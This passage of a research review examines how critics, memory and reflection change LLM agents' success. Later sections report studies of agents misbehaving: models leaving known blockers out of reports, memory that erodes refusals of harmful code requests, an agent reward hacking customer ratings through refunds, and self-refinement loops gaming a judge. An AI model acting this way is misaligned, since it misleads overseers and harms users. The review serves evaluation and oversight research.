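- $s$, the share of this flagged work that the agent then repairs
- $q$, the share of successful work that the critic wrongly flags
- $g$, the share of this wrongly flagged work that the agent then spoils

If the agent would succeed on a share $A$ of tasks without a critic, its success rate changes by

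$$\Delta = (1-A)\,h\,s - A\,q\,g$$

The usual measures of a critic's accuracy cover only $h$ and $q$. The other two rates depend largely on how the agent responds.

Suppose an agent completes 800 of 1,000 tasks. A critic flags 180 of the 200 failures and 80 of the 800 successes, so 90% of its verdicts are right. The agent repairs 15% of the failures the critic caught, which adds 27 successes. It also spoils half of the successes the critic wrongly flagged, which removes 40. The success rate falls from 80% to 78.7%. A perfect critic would avoid this loss, but if the agent still repaired only 15% of its failures, the success rate would rise by only three percentage points.

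Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured much larger losses. They trained a small model to predict during a run whether an agent would fail. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a failing example a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted risk was high enough, the scaffold either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its prompt.

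The researchers tried four versions of this set-up with agents built on three open models. The table gives each agent's success rate without the critic and with whichever version worked best.

| Agent's model | HotpotQA, 100 questions | GAIA, 30 assistant tasks | ALFWorld, 202 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
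| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The same critic left GLM-4.7's HotpotQA score unchanged and cut MiniMax-M2.1's by about 26 points. Much of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself. On HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 49% when interrupted at random moments and 51% when the critic chose the moments for the same number of interruptions.

More detailed criticism did not reliably help. Replacing the standard warning with a specific explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen-3-8B's score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The critic that triggered the warnings had only 0.6 billion parameters, so a much stronger one might still help. A 14-billion-parameter version predicted failure no better, probably because the training data were limited.

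Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using a critic. In their own pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, the interventions rescued about 12% of runs that would have failed and spoiled about 56% of those that would have succeeded. At these rates, a critic helps only if the agent fails more often than

$$\frac{0.56}{0.12+0.56} \approx 82\%$$

of the time. This agent failed on 89% of tasks, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain. The 56% is a rough estimate, however, because an agent that succeeds on 11% of 50 tasks has only about five successes to spoil in each pass. The agents were also limited to 15 actions per task, which may explain their very low ALFWorld scores.

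A critic can also get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks rather than bad attempts. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends testing whether the critic can tell successes from failures on the same task. It also recommends judging each alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, with equal numbers of attempts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares only runs by the same model on the same task.

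### Different models often make the same mistakes

A different model is a useful critic only if it doesn't share too many of the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between models that were both accurate.

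Suppose a critic answers each question itself and flags the agent's answer if the two differ. If the critic is wrong on half of the questions that the agent gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option as the agent in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the agent's errors. If it picked among the wrong options at random, it would miss 17%. A copy of the agent that always gave the same answers would miss every error, so a different model still has an advantage.

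Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of zero means the models agree no more than expected. Across 130 models, similarity rose with ability, even between models from different developers.

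The researchers also had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. After adjustment for accuracy, every judge tended to give higher scores to models similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The study shows a correlation, so something other than similarity might explain the higher scores.

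Tests in other fields also found shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini averaged 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select that model's answer.

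Agreement between models from different companies is weak evidence that an answer is right, even when both models are confident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models were all wrong on six of 46 hard science questions, and that the models tended to be confident in the errors they shared. The sample is too small to estimate how common shared errors are.

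### Do models favour their own work?

A model may also be too lenient when it reviews its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight models favoured their own answers, and labelling the answers with the models' names slightly reduced the effect. The difference was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

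*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies often mistook uncertainty for self-preference. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judges often preferred that answer too. Such uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

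Ansari and colleagues didn't use this control, but uncertainty alone probably can't explain their result. A judge that ranked answers partly at random would tend to place the best answers too low, yet even the models with the best answers ranked their own higher than the other judges did. A model might do this without recognising its own writing, since its judgement may favour whatever it chose to write.

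Most of these studies measured rankings or scores, but a critic has to find specific faults. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tested this more directly by having models look for errors in reasoning about audio recordings. Most were better at judging other models' reasoning than their own, but two were better at judging their own, so a separate critic is not always an improvement.

### Self-critique, a stronger model and a trained critic

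*The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared several critics by pairing each with the same agent. The agent, built on Llama-3-8B, worked in WebShop, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items. At each step it proposed five actions, received a critique of each, and then chose what to do.

The researchers tested the original model and a version they had fine-tuned on expert examples. The table gives the average score out of 100 across the three environments.

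| Critic | Original agent | Fine-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| The agent's own model | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Small model trained as a critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

Self-critique made both the original and the fine-tuned agent worse. GPT-4o was a better critic than the agents themselves, and its advantage was much larger with the weak original agent. However, its criticism still lowered the fine-tuned agent's WebShop score from 76.1 to 55.7. GPT-4o averaged 45.5 when it did the tasks itself, well above the 32.3 that the original agent reached with GPT-4o's criticism, so a developer choosing between those two setups would have done better to use GPT-4o as the agent.

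The trained critic had only eight billion parameters but did much better than GPT-4o. It was trained on critiques that GPT-4 wrote with access to an expert's solution, and only on those that led to success. It therefore had knowledge of how to solve tasks in these environments that GPT-4o lacked when it acted as the critic. According to the paper, 350 of the training tasks came from ScienceWorld's test set, so some may also be among the 200 tasks used to score the agents there.

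The complete system, Critique-Guided Improvement, also trains the agent to use the criticism. It averaged 74.2, compared with 58.2 for an agent that learned from its own successful attempts without a critic. When Yang and colleagues removed the examples of critiques and responses from the agent's first round of training, its score fell from 68.5 to 50.4. These results show that training can make criticism much more useful, but because the method changes the weights of both the critic and the agent, they don't show what a developer can achieve by prompting alone.

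Work on written reasoning also supports trained critics, though the gains vary. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained only the critic and kept the answering model fixed. One answer revised after criticism was more accurate than a majority vote of 12 answers from a model trained directly on the problems. *RefCritic* (2025) found a smaller advantage on AIME 2025, a maths competition. Self-critique gave strong models little or no gain over majority voting. A separate 14-billion-parameter critic raised the score of one of them, QwQ, to 1.5 points above voting and 1.1 points above self-critique. The competition has 30 problems, so 1.5 points is less than half a problem.

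Training a model to criticise doesn't necessarily make it good at judging its own finished work. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a coding model trained partly on critique, which helped it write better solutions. But when the model wrote ten solutions to each problem and judged each one 64 times, choosing the solution with the most favourable verdicts did not improve results.

### A small critic may be enough

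The model that revises the work may matter more than the critic. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) divided a task among a writer, a critic and a reviser, then changed the size of one model at a time, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On a meeting-scheduling task, changing the critic's size moved the score by at most 9 points, while changing the reviser's size moved it by 32. On a task about making programs faster, the differences were 4 points for the critic and 50 for the reviser.

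One schedule gave Ronald a 60-minute meeting when he needed 75, and started Nancy's meeting before she was free. The smallest critic's feedback covered only the first problem, which was still useful, while the largest critic's covered both. In a sample of critiques of logic puzzles, people rated 64% of the smallest critic's comments and 70% of the largest critic's as at least not misleading.

A weak reviser could make an answer worse even when given good advice. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revised work scored lower than the first draft. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made an answer worse, and in 41 of them the critique had not been misleading. The reviser had usually changed parts that were already right while trying to fix something else.

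Revising with a critique from even the smallest critic did better than an extra revision without one, by about 4 to 11 points on average. But these averages include weak revisers, and Yang and colleagues did not compare criticism with the same number of fresh attempts. The finding supports spending more on the reviser than on the critic, at least for single revisions with similar models.

### Checking work against the live app

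A critic with access to an app can find out whether the agent's actions worked. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested such a critic against three other kinds of help:

- Critic feedback: the agent's own model inspected a copy of the environment without changing it. If it found a problem, it sent a critique and a corrected next action.
- Memory-based guidance: the same model read the agent's recent steps and a note about common failures on other tasks, then suggested what to do next.
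- Stronger-model assistance: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, chose the next action.
- Reflection: the agent's model reviewed its progress towards the goal.

The agents used two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, and worked on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. Li and colleagues recorded 1,864 ordinary runs. They then returned to every step except the last in each run, gave one kind of help, and let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 continuations. In many of them, the help made a run fail that had originally succeeded. On successful AppWorld runs, help at a random step lowered the success rate by as much as 14 points with Gemma and 32 with Qwen.

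The researchers used these results to train a monitor that decides whether and when to help, based on how uncertain the model seems at each step. The monitor also limits how often it interrupts successful runs. The table shows the gains with Gemma in percentage points. In each pair, the first number is for a monitor that returns to an earlier step after the run ends, and the second is for one that acts during the run.

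| Kind of help | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop | Tokens per use on AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based guidance | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 | 3,589 |
| Critic feedback | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 | 6,300 |
| Stronger-model assistance | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 | 6,515 |
| Reflection | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 | 2,261 |

Memory-based guidance did best in every column and used fewer tokens than the critic. With Qwen on AppWorld, the critic used about 20,100 tokens each time, compared with 6,600 for memory-based guidance. In both cases, most of the total token use came from the extra steps the agent took afterwards. These figures leave out the tokens used for the continuations needed to train the monitor.

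The memory note drew on failed training tasks from the same benchmark, so it contained information that the critic lacked. It also stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, while the critic's correction concerned the next action. Li and colleagues did not test a critic that also had the note, so the result doesn't show that checking the app is useless. A developer whose agent does similar tasks repeatedly may benefit from such a note, but an agent facing an unfamiliar app would have no past failures to draw on.

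Some of the critic's gain may have come from running part of the task again. With Gemma on ALFWorld, returning to an earlier step without adding a message gained 4.6 points, one point less than the critic gained after finished runs. On WebShop, the same control gained 2.4 points, about half of the critic's gain. The monitor that used memory-based guidance did better than such reruns in most settings, but the study doesn't report a matching comparison for the critic.

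### When to criticise

Criticism before every action can stop a mistake before it affects later steps, but it takes more computation and gives the critic many chances to interrupt good work. In Critique-Guided Improvement, the agent changed its planned actions most often in the first fifth of a run, which Yang and colleagues think helped it avoid fruitless searches. Vasudev and colleagues found the opposite on HotpotQA, where the harm came from interruptions at the first two steps, when the agent was often about to answer correctly. When the critic could interrupt only after step five, the agent using Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 53%, four points lower than with no critic.

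The two results are compatible. Llama-3-8B usually failed without help and had a critic that knew the environment well, while the HotpotQA agents already answered most questions correctly and received little useful information from theirs.

In the AppWorld runs that help could rescue, the best time to help was usually around the middle, but the first step that a judge labelled as wrong usually came in the last third. Help that waits for a visible mistake may therefore come too late. Milestones such as a completed payment seem a sensible time for a check because they give the critic a definite result to verify. However, Li and colleagues chose steps by predicted benefit and did not test fixed milestones.

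A critic that waits until the end can take the whole run into account. This gave the memory-based monitor a clear advantage only on ALFWorld, where Qwen succeeded in 78.4% of tasks, compared with 71.1% when the monitor acted during the run. A critic can also choose between finished attempts without disturbing either one. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that on HotpotQA, a perfect choice between two attempts would add 7 to 11 points, while interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would add 4 to 8. Choosing between attempts requires two full runs, however, and no real critic chooses perfectly.

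Both options also work only if the agent can start again from an earlier state. A simulator allows this, but an agent can't take back an email or undo every payment. The critic has to check actions like these before the agent takes them.

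## How do these additions change an agent's conduct?

Written instructions can make an agent more honest about its failures, and stored experience can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests and more inclined to seek good ratings. A success rate may not show either change, because an agent that hides a problem from its user can score the same as one that reports it.

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it reported that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce how often the models leave known obstacles out of their reports (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). For example, an agent might hand in its work without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to make such omissions, according to OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2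 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

People wrote those instructions, so the result supports human-written guidelines but doesn't show that an agent can learn honesty from its own record. The effect may also be weaker in ordinary work than in tests. According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and a model might report obstacles more readily when it recognises a possible test.

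### Memory can weaken refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied "misevolution", their term for an agent's conduct getting worse as it learns. One of their agents, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in the prompt.

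| What the prompt contained | Requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Strategies from earlier work | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| The same, with a note to treat them only as a reference | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The model's weights stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the change in conduct. It is less clear what about the text was responsible, because the comparison was with an empty memory, and any long prompt about getting code to work might make a model less careful. A control with human-written coding advice of the same length would help settle this. The fall in refusals also overstates the rise in harm, since the agent neither refused nor completed the attack in about a quarter of cases.

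Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience, so they tried the two-sentence note in the last row, which told the agent to make an independent decision based on the current situation. The refusal rate had fallen by 45 percentage points, and the note recovered 12.5 of them.

Some agents store working code as well as advice, and code that was adequate for one task may be unsafe for the next. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive, and might save a tool for doing so. It then had to unpack one that might contain a file path designed to reach a protected system file. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely on the second task in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the saved tool was flawed from the start, and sometimes it was sound but the agent left out a necessary check when reusing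 it.

That figure doesn't show that reusing code is riskier than writing new code, because the agents might have made the same mistakes writing from scratch. Another example in the paper shows more clearly how reuse can cause harm. An agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in patients' ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify someone.

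### When a good rating replaces the user's aim

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Researchers usually see it when training changes a model's weights, but in 2024 some found that it can also happen through text alone, while the weights stay fixed.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model repeatedly revised a text while another rated it using criteria written by people. Let $\hat{r}(y)$ be the judge's rating of a text $y$ and $u(y)$ its real value to the user. Reward hacking occurs between rounds $k$ and $k+1$ when

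$$\hat{r}(y_{k+1}) > \hat{r}(y_k) \quad\text{but}\quad u(y_{k+1}) \le u(y_k)$$

The loop can't detect this because it only has access to $\hat{r}$. The problem was less severe with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. It was worse when the writer and the judge shared a context, and giving them different contexts reduced it in GPT-3.5. This is a reason not to show a critic everything the agent has read, though these models are very old.

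*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reported that learning from rewards within the context window can make honest models reward hack.

A memory bank can carry the same problem from one task to the next. Shao and colleagues wrote histories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed an agent's past actions and the feedback on them, and was followed by a new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The reply followed a pattern that had gone well in the agent's recorded history.

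The seven models gave unsafe responses in an average of 71.8% of cases with these histories and in none without them. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, so a highly capable model is not necessarily safe in this test. The note telling models to treat memories only as a reference lowered the average to 51.4%.

Because the researchers designed the histories to make a bad shortcut tempting, the results show how models respond to a misleading record, but not how often an agent would build one up by itself. A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service gives some evidence on this. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, received ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently refunded an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a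 way to get high ratings.

Ten requests per check is a small number, and another simulation might have gone differently. But the explanation is plausible, because a rating measures how pleased the customer is, not what the refund cost the shop.

Choosing between drafts can have a similar effect without any memory. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to find the sequence of steps that worked best on HumanEval. That sequence had the model write three answers, then combined them or chose one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to favour more detailed answers. In one case, it chose working code for contacting an attacker's server over a harmless simulation that only printed text. Adding a safety instruction to this step reduced successful attacks only to 77.5%.

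### How closely agents copy their own past work

In the refund case, the agent repeated an earlier action. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of repetition in three agents built mainly on GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about patient records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. Before each task, the scaffold retrieved one to four similar past tasks and the agent's outputs for them.

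The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience following". Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so some of this correlation would appear even if the agent copied nothing. The effect of storing different kinds of attempt is better evidence of copying. The table gives each agent's success rate.

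| What the agent added to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. An agent that retrieves a wrong answer tends to repeat it, and if the scaffold stores the repetition too, the agent is even more likely to retrieve the mistake on the next similar task. The false diagnoses in Reflexion's notes and the distance formula that spread through ReasoningBank's map tasks probably lasted for much the same reason.

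Having a model choose what to store more than doubled the success rate on patient records compared with storing everything, but it made the driving agent perform worse than storing nothing. Developers therefore can't assume that an automatic filter makes a growing memory safe.

### When a true record becomes false

A record in an agent's memory can go out of date after the agent writes it. If a customer moves from Leeds to York, an append-only memory, like the one that did worse than no memory in the test Bronsdon described, holds both addresses. A similarity search may then return the old address with nothing to mark it as out of date, whereas an agent without memory would have to ask the customer for the address.

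Outdated memories can also make an agent act more dangerously. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested whether models that process images and text could find a route past deadly hazards using a partly outdated memory of the layout. In the main test with GPT-4o, the agent that trusted this memory reached its goal in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. With no memory, it reached its goal in 28.8% and died in 28.0%.

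The success rates differ by about 14 points, while the death rates differ by 46. In many of the runs without memory, the agent neither reached the goal nor died, which is a much less serious failure than dying. Runs in which the agent trusted the old memory and died were also short, lasting around eight steps, compared with 14 or 15 for a successful run. The agents seem to have walked straight into hazards that their notes had marked as safe.

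A simple calculation shows when an old record is still worth using. Let $v$ be the probability that the record is still true. The agent succeeds with probability $a$ if it uses a true record, $b$ if it uses a false one, and $n$ if it uses none. Using the record helps when

$$v\,a + (1-v)\,b > n, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad v > \frac{n-b}{a-b}$$

With invented values of $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.1$ and $n = 0.5$, the agent should use the record only if it is more likely true than false. If the fact has a 2% chance of changing each day and does not change back, the probability $v$ that the record is still true after $t$ days is $0.98^t$, which falls below one half after 34 days. The agent should stop using the record much sooner if a false one could cause serious harm.

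### Expiry dates, checks and deletion

The same calculation is one way to set an expiry date. It works for facts that change at a roughly known rate, such as prices or staff lists, but does little to prevent harm from bad rules. The refund habit caused damage within ten rounds of the incident that started it, while an old warning about a dangerous command may still be correct years later.

Checking each memory entry before use avoids having to guess how long it will stay accurate. *When Memory Lies* tested this by removing outdated entries before the agent read them. When the outdated entries were already identified, filtering them out raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points in two sets of conditions. A filter trained to identify them from text did nearly as well. For all four models tested, checking entries was safer than trusting them all, but for Claude and Qwen, having no memory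 was at least as safe as checking.

*StaleBench* (2026) tested a different repair, which identifies the subject of a question and merges the stored memories about it. When a small Qwen model maintained the memory, the repair raised the score from 0.673 to 0.927. With a larger model, GLM-4.6, the score was 0.807 both before and after. How much a repair helps therefore depends on which errors the model maintaining the memory has already caught or made.

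A strict program may also keep out records that a model would accept. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) added outdated records to agents' data. The measured harm was 0.20 when a language model extracted the facts to store, and at most 0.05 when fixed text patterns did, because the patterns rejected many of those records. The study was a small pilot, and the 0.20 was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

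Xiong and colleagues propose deleting records that the agent seldom retrieves or that have led to poor results. Combining this with selective storage improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of deletion. Judging a record by its later results can catch an error that looks reasonable, but it depends on how those results are scored. A system that used customer ratings would have kept the refund habit.

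A rule's error can also survive after someone deletes the rule. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's actions, and a model then draws a new rule with the same fault from the resulting trajectory. They propose storing only trajectories and outcomes, and writing new guidance for each task. On tasks held back for testing, this design had the highest overall success rate of the memory designs they compared and used the fewest model calls on average.

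This design has no permanent list of rules, which makes the agent's guidance harder to review. A reviewer has to read the trajectories or inspect the guidance each time a model writes it.

### Citing sources and human review

If each rule lists the episodes behind it, a reviewer can check whether those episodes support it. When a fact changes, such links also help the reviewer find what else to recheck. Suppose an agent notes that a supplier delivers on Mondays, concludes that stock will run low on Sundays, and decides to place orders on Wednesdays. If the supplier moves its delivery day, the conclusion and the decision may both be wrong, although neither mentions Monday.

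*PACMI* (2026) describes a system that follows such links and marks the later entries as invalid too. Its benchmark has 100 cases, each with a chain of three memories like the one above and three others that the system should leave alone. One is related but still true, one only sounds similar, and one has nothing to do with the change. The questions cover the past as well as the present, so a system that deleted the old delivery day would fail some of them. Links to sources can also help developers trace false memories that an attacker has planted.

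But a citation shows only where a rule came from. The refund rule could have cited a real, highly rated conversation. Dixit and colleagues' result with Reflexion is also discouraging. When they made the agent quote the failed step, it still solved no more tasks than an agent with no memory.

Human review should catch some of these errors, because a shop manager would recognise that refunding everyone is a bad policy. But the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. Xiong and colleagues describe the best-performing row in their table as strict human evaluation, but a program judged the attempts by comparing each one with the correct answer (an oracle label). Real reviewers would make mistakes, often wouldn't know the correct answer, and would have had to judge 2,392 attempts for the patient-records agent alone. Reviewing the rules would take far less time than reviewing every attempt,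 especially if people focused on rules about money, private data and actions that can't be undone.

### Does readable memory make oversight easier?

A reviewer can spot and delete a sentence such as "offer a refund to get a high rating", but reading less obvious text may not reveal what it will make the agent do. Shao and colleagues remark that the sequence of steps AFlow chose looked innocuous, even though it made the agent far more likely to produce harmful code.

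Agents also ignore some of what they read. In the hardest tasks in *When Does Memory Help?*, the scaffold retrieved the correct, most recent value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval barely changed this. In episodes that involved several facts, even agents with a clean transcript of everything that had happened ignored up to half of the facts they had. Putting a good safety rule in a memory file therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave safely.

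What the agents received may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that agents copy their past work closely. Xiong and colleagues' agents saw complete examples of similar tasks, which are easy to imitate, while the agents in *When Does Memory Help?* had to pick out a particular fact and recognise that it mattered.

Reviewers therefore need to test the agent as well as read its memory. A developer could run the agent on a fixed set of harmful requests, blocked tasks and unreasonable demands after every few updates. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent would have passed such a test at round 50 and failed it at round 60.

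## How can one tell which component caused a gain?

Researchers have to run the agent with and without a component to find out whether it helped, and keep everything else the same, including the model, the number of attempts, the token budget and the feedback. Many published comparisons don't manage this, because adding memory, guidelines or critique usually changes something else too. Any other difference that could explain the result is called a confound.

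### Extra attempts and extra computation

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt and learns nothing in between. If an oracle label stops it as soon as it succeeds, its chance of success within three attempts is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$$

A method that allows three attempts would therefore score 66%, compared with 30% for a single attempt, even if its notes were useless.

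Real agents gain less from retrying than this formula predicts, because some tasks are much harder than others. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems per attempt. At that rate, the formula predicts that it would solve 88% within five attempts, but it solved 52.9%. The effect of retries therefore has to be measured on the same tasks.

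In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, Li and Tao (2026) compared repeated attempts with and without reflection on 89 command-line tasks. Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 7.9% of the tasks in one attempt, 23.6% within five attempts, and 25.8% within five when it also read reflections on the earlier ones. Reflection therefore added about two percentage points, or two tasks. Comparing only the first and last figures would credit reflection with the full 18-point gain, most of which came from the extra attempts.

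Reflection can beat plain retries. In *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design algorithms, both methods started from the same 119 failed first attempts. One retry with reflection solved 94 of these cases, while one fresh attempt solved 67. By the tenth attempt, reflection's lead had shrunk from 27 cases to seven, so its main benefit was solving cases in fewer attempts.

Reflection also uses extra tokens. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a plain retry on a Python bug cost about $0.021, and adding a reflection cost another $0.009. At those prices, 100 retries with reflection cost as much as about 143 plain ones. With small models, the plain retries may be better value. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that Self-Refine and Reflexion did worse than repeated sampling when given the same number of tokens, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion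 parameters. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), reflection scored 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it matched fresh attempts but used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* also describes a component that never ran. Its version of Reflexion retried only when the model labeled its own answer wrong, and Qwen2.5-1.5B labeled every answer right, so the "Reflexion" score was the score of a single answer. Forcing the loop to run lowered the score below the baseline. Logging how often each component acts would reveal this problem.

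### Simple retries against elaborate coding agents

The best-known warning about attempts and cost is *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues. They ran several elaborate coding agents five times each on HumanEval and compared them with two simple retry methods. Both methods had GPT-4 try again, up to five times, if its program failed the example tests supplied with the problem. One also made the model's choices more random with each attempt. The coding agents could use example tests too.

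| Method, with GPT-4 | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Plain retries | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Retries with increasing randomness | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, which debugs a program by checking it step by step as it runs | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, which searches through alternative solutions | 88.0% | $134.50 |

The best elaborate agent solved about as many problems as the best retry method but cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much and solved fewer. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that there was no good evidence that planning, reflection or debugging caused the gains reported for such agents.

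GPT-4 alone left only about 17 problems unsolved, so these methods had little room to improve on it, and the result doesn't show that they are useless. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that the methods might help on harder programming tasks. The comparison is still useful because the papers introducing the agents had not tested them against such retries.

### Oracle labels

The 66% in the first example depends on an oracle label to identify correct answers. Without any check on its answers, the agent would have no basis for choosing between attempts and would still succeed 30% of the time.

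Suppose instead that a model judges each answer, accepting 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On each attempt, there is a 27% chance of a right answer that the judge accepts, a 21% chance of a wrong one that it accepts, and a 52% chance that it rejects the answer. If the agent submits its third answer whatever the judge decides, its chance of success is

$$0.27\,(1 + 0.52 + 0.52^2) + 0.52^2 \times 0.03 \approx 0.49$$

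The last term covers cases where the third answer is right but the judge rejects it. The same agent, with the same three attempts, would score 66% with an oracle label, 49% with this judge and 30% with no check. Removing the label can even turn a gain into a loss, as Huang and colleagues found with self-correction.

### Weak baselines

A component may appear to work because it fixes a problem that a simpler change would also have fixed. In Huang and colleagues' word-list test, for example, one clearer sentence in the first prompt helped more than self-correction did.

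An old model can also make a weak baseline. Agent Workflow Memory raised the success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WebArena from 32.7% to 36.3%. The newer agent in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* completed 54.8% of tasks with no memory, so the original gain is weak evidence of how much the method would help a current agent.

### Lucky runs

A score from a limited number of tasks is only an estimate. If an agent succeeds on 60% of 134 tasks, the size of the ALFWorld test set, the usual 95% interval extends

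$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{134}} \approx 0.083$$

or about 8 points either side. Two agents that score 57% and 62% may well be equally good.

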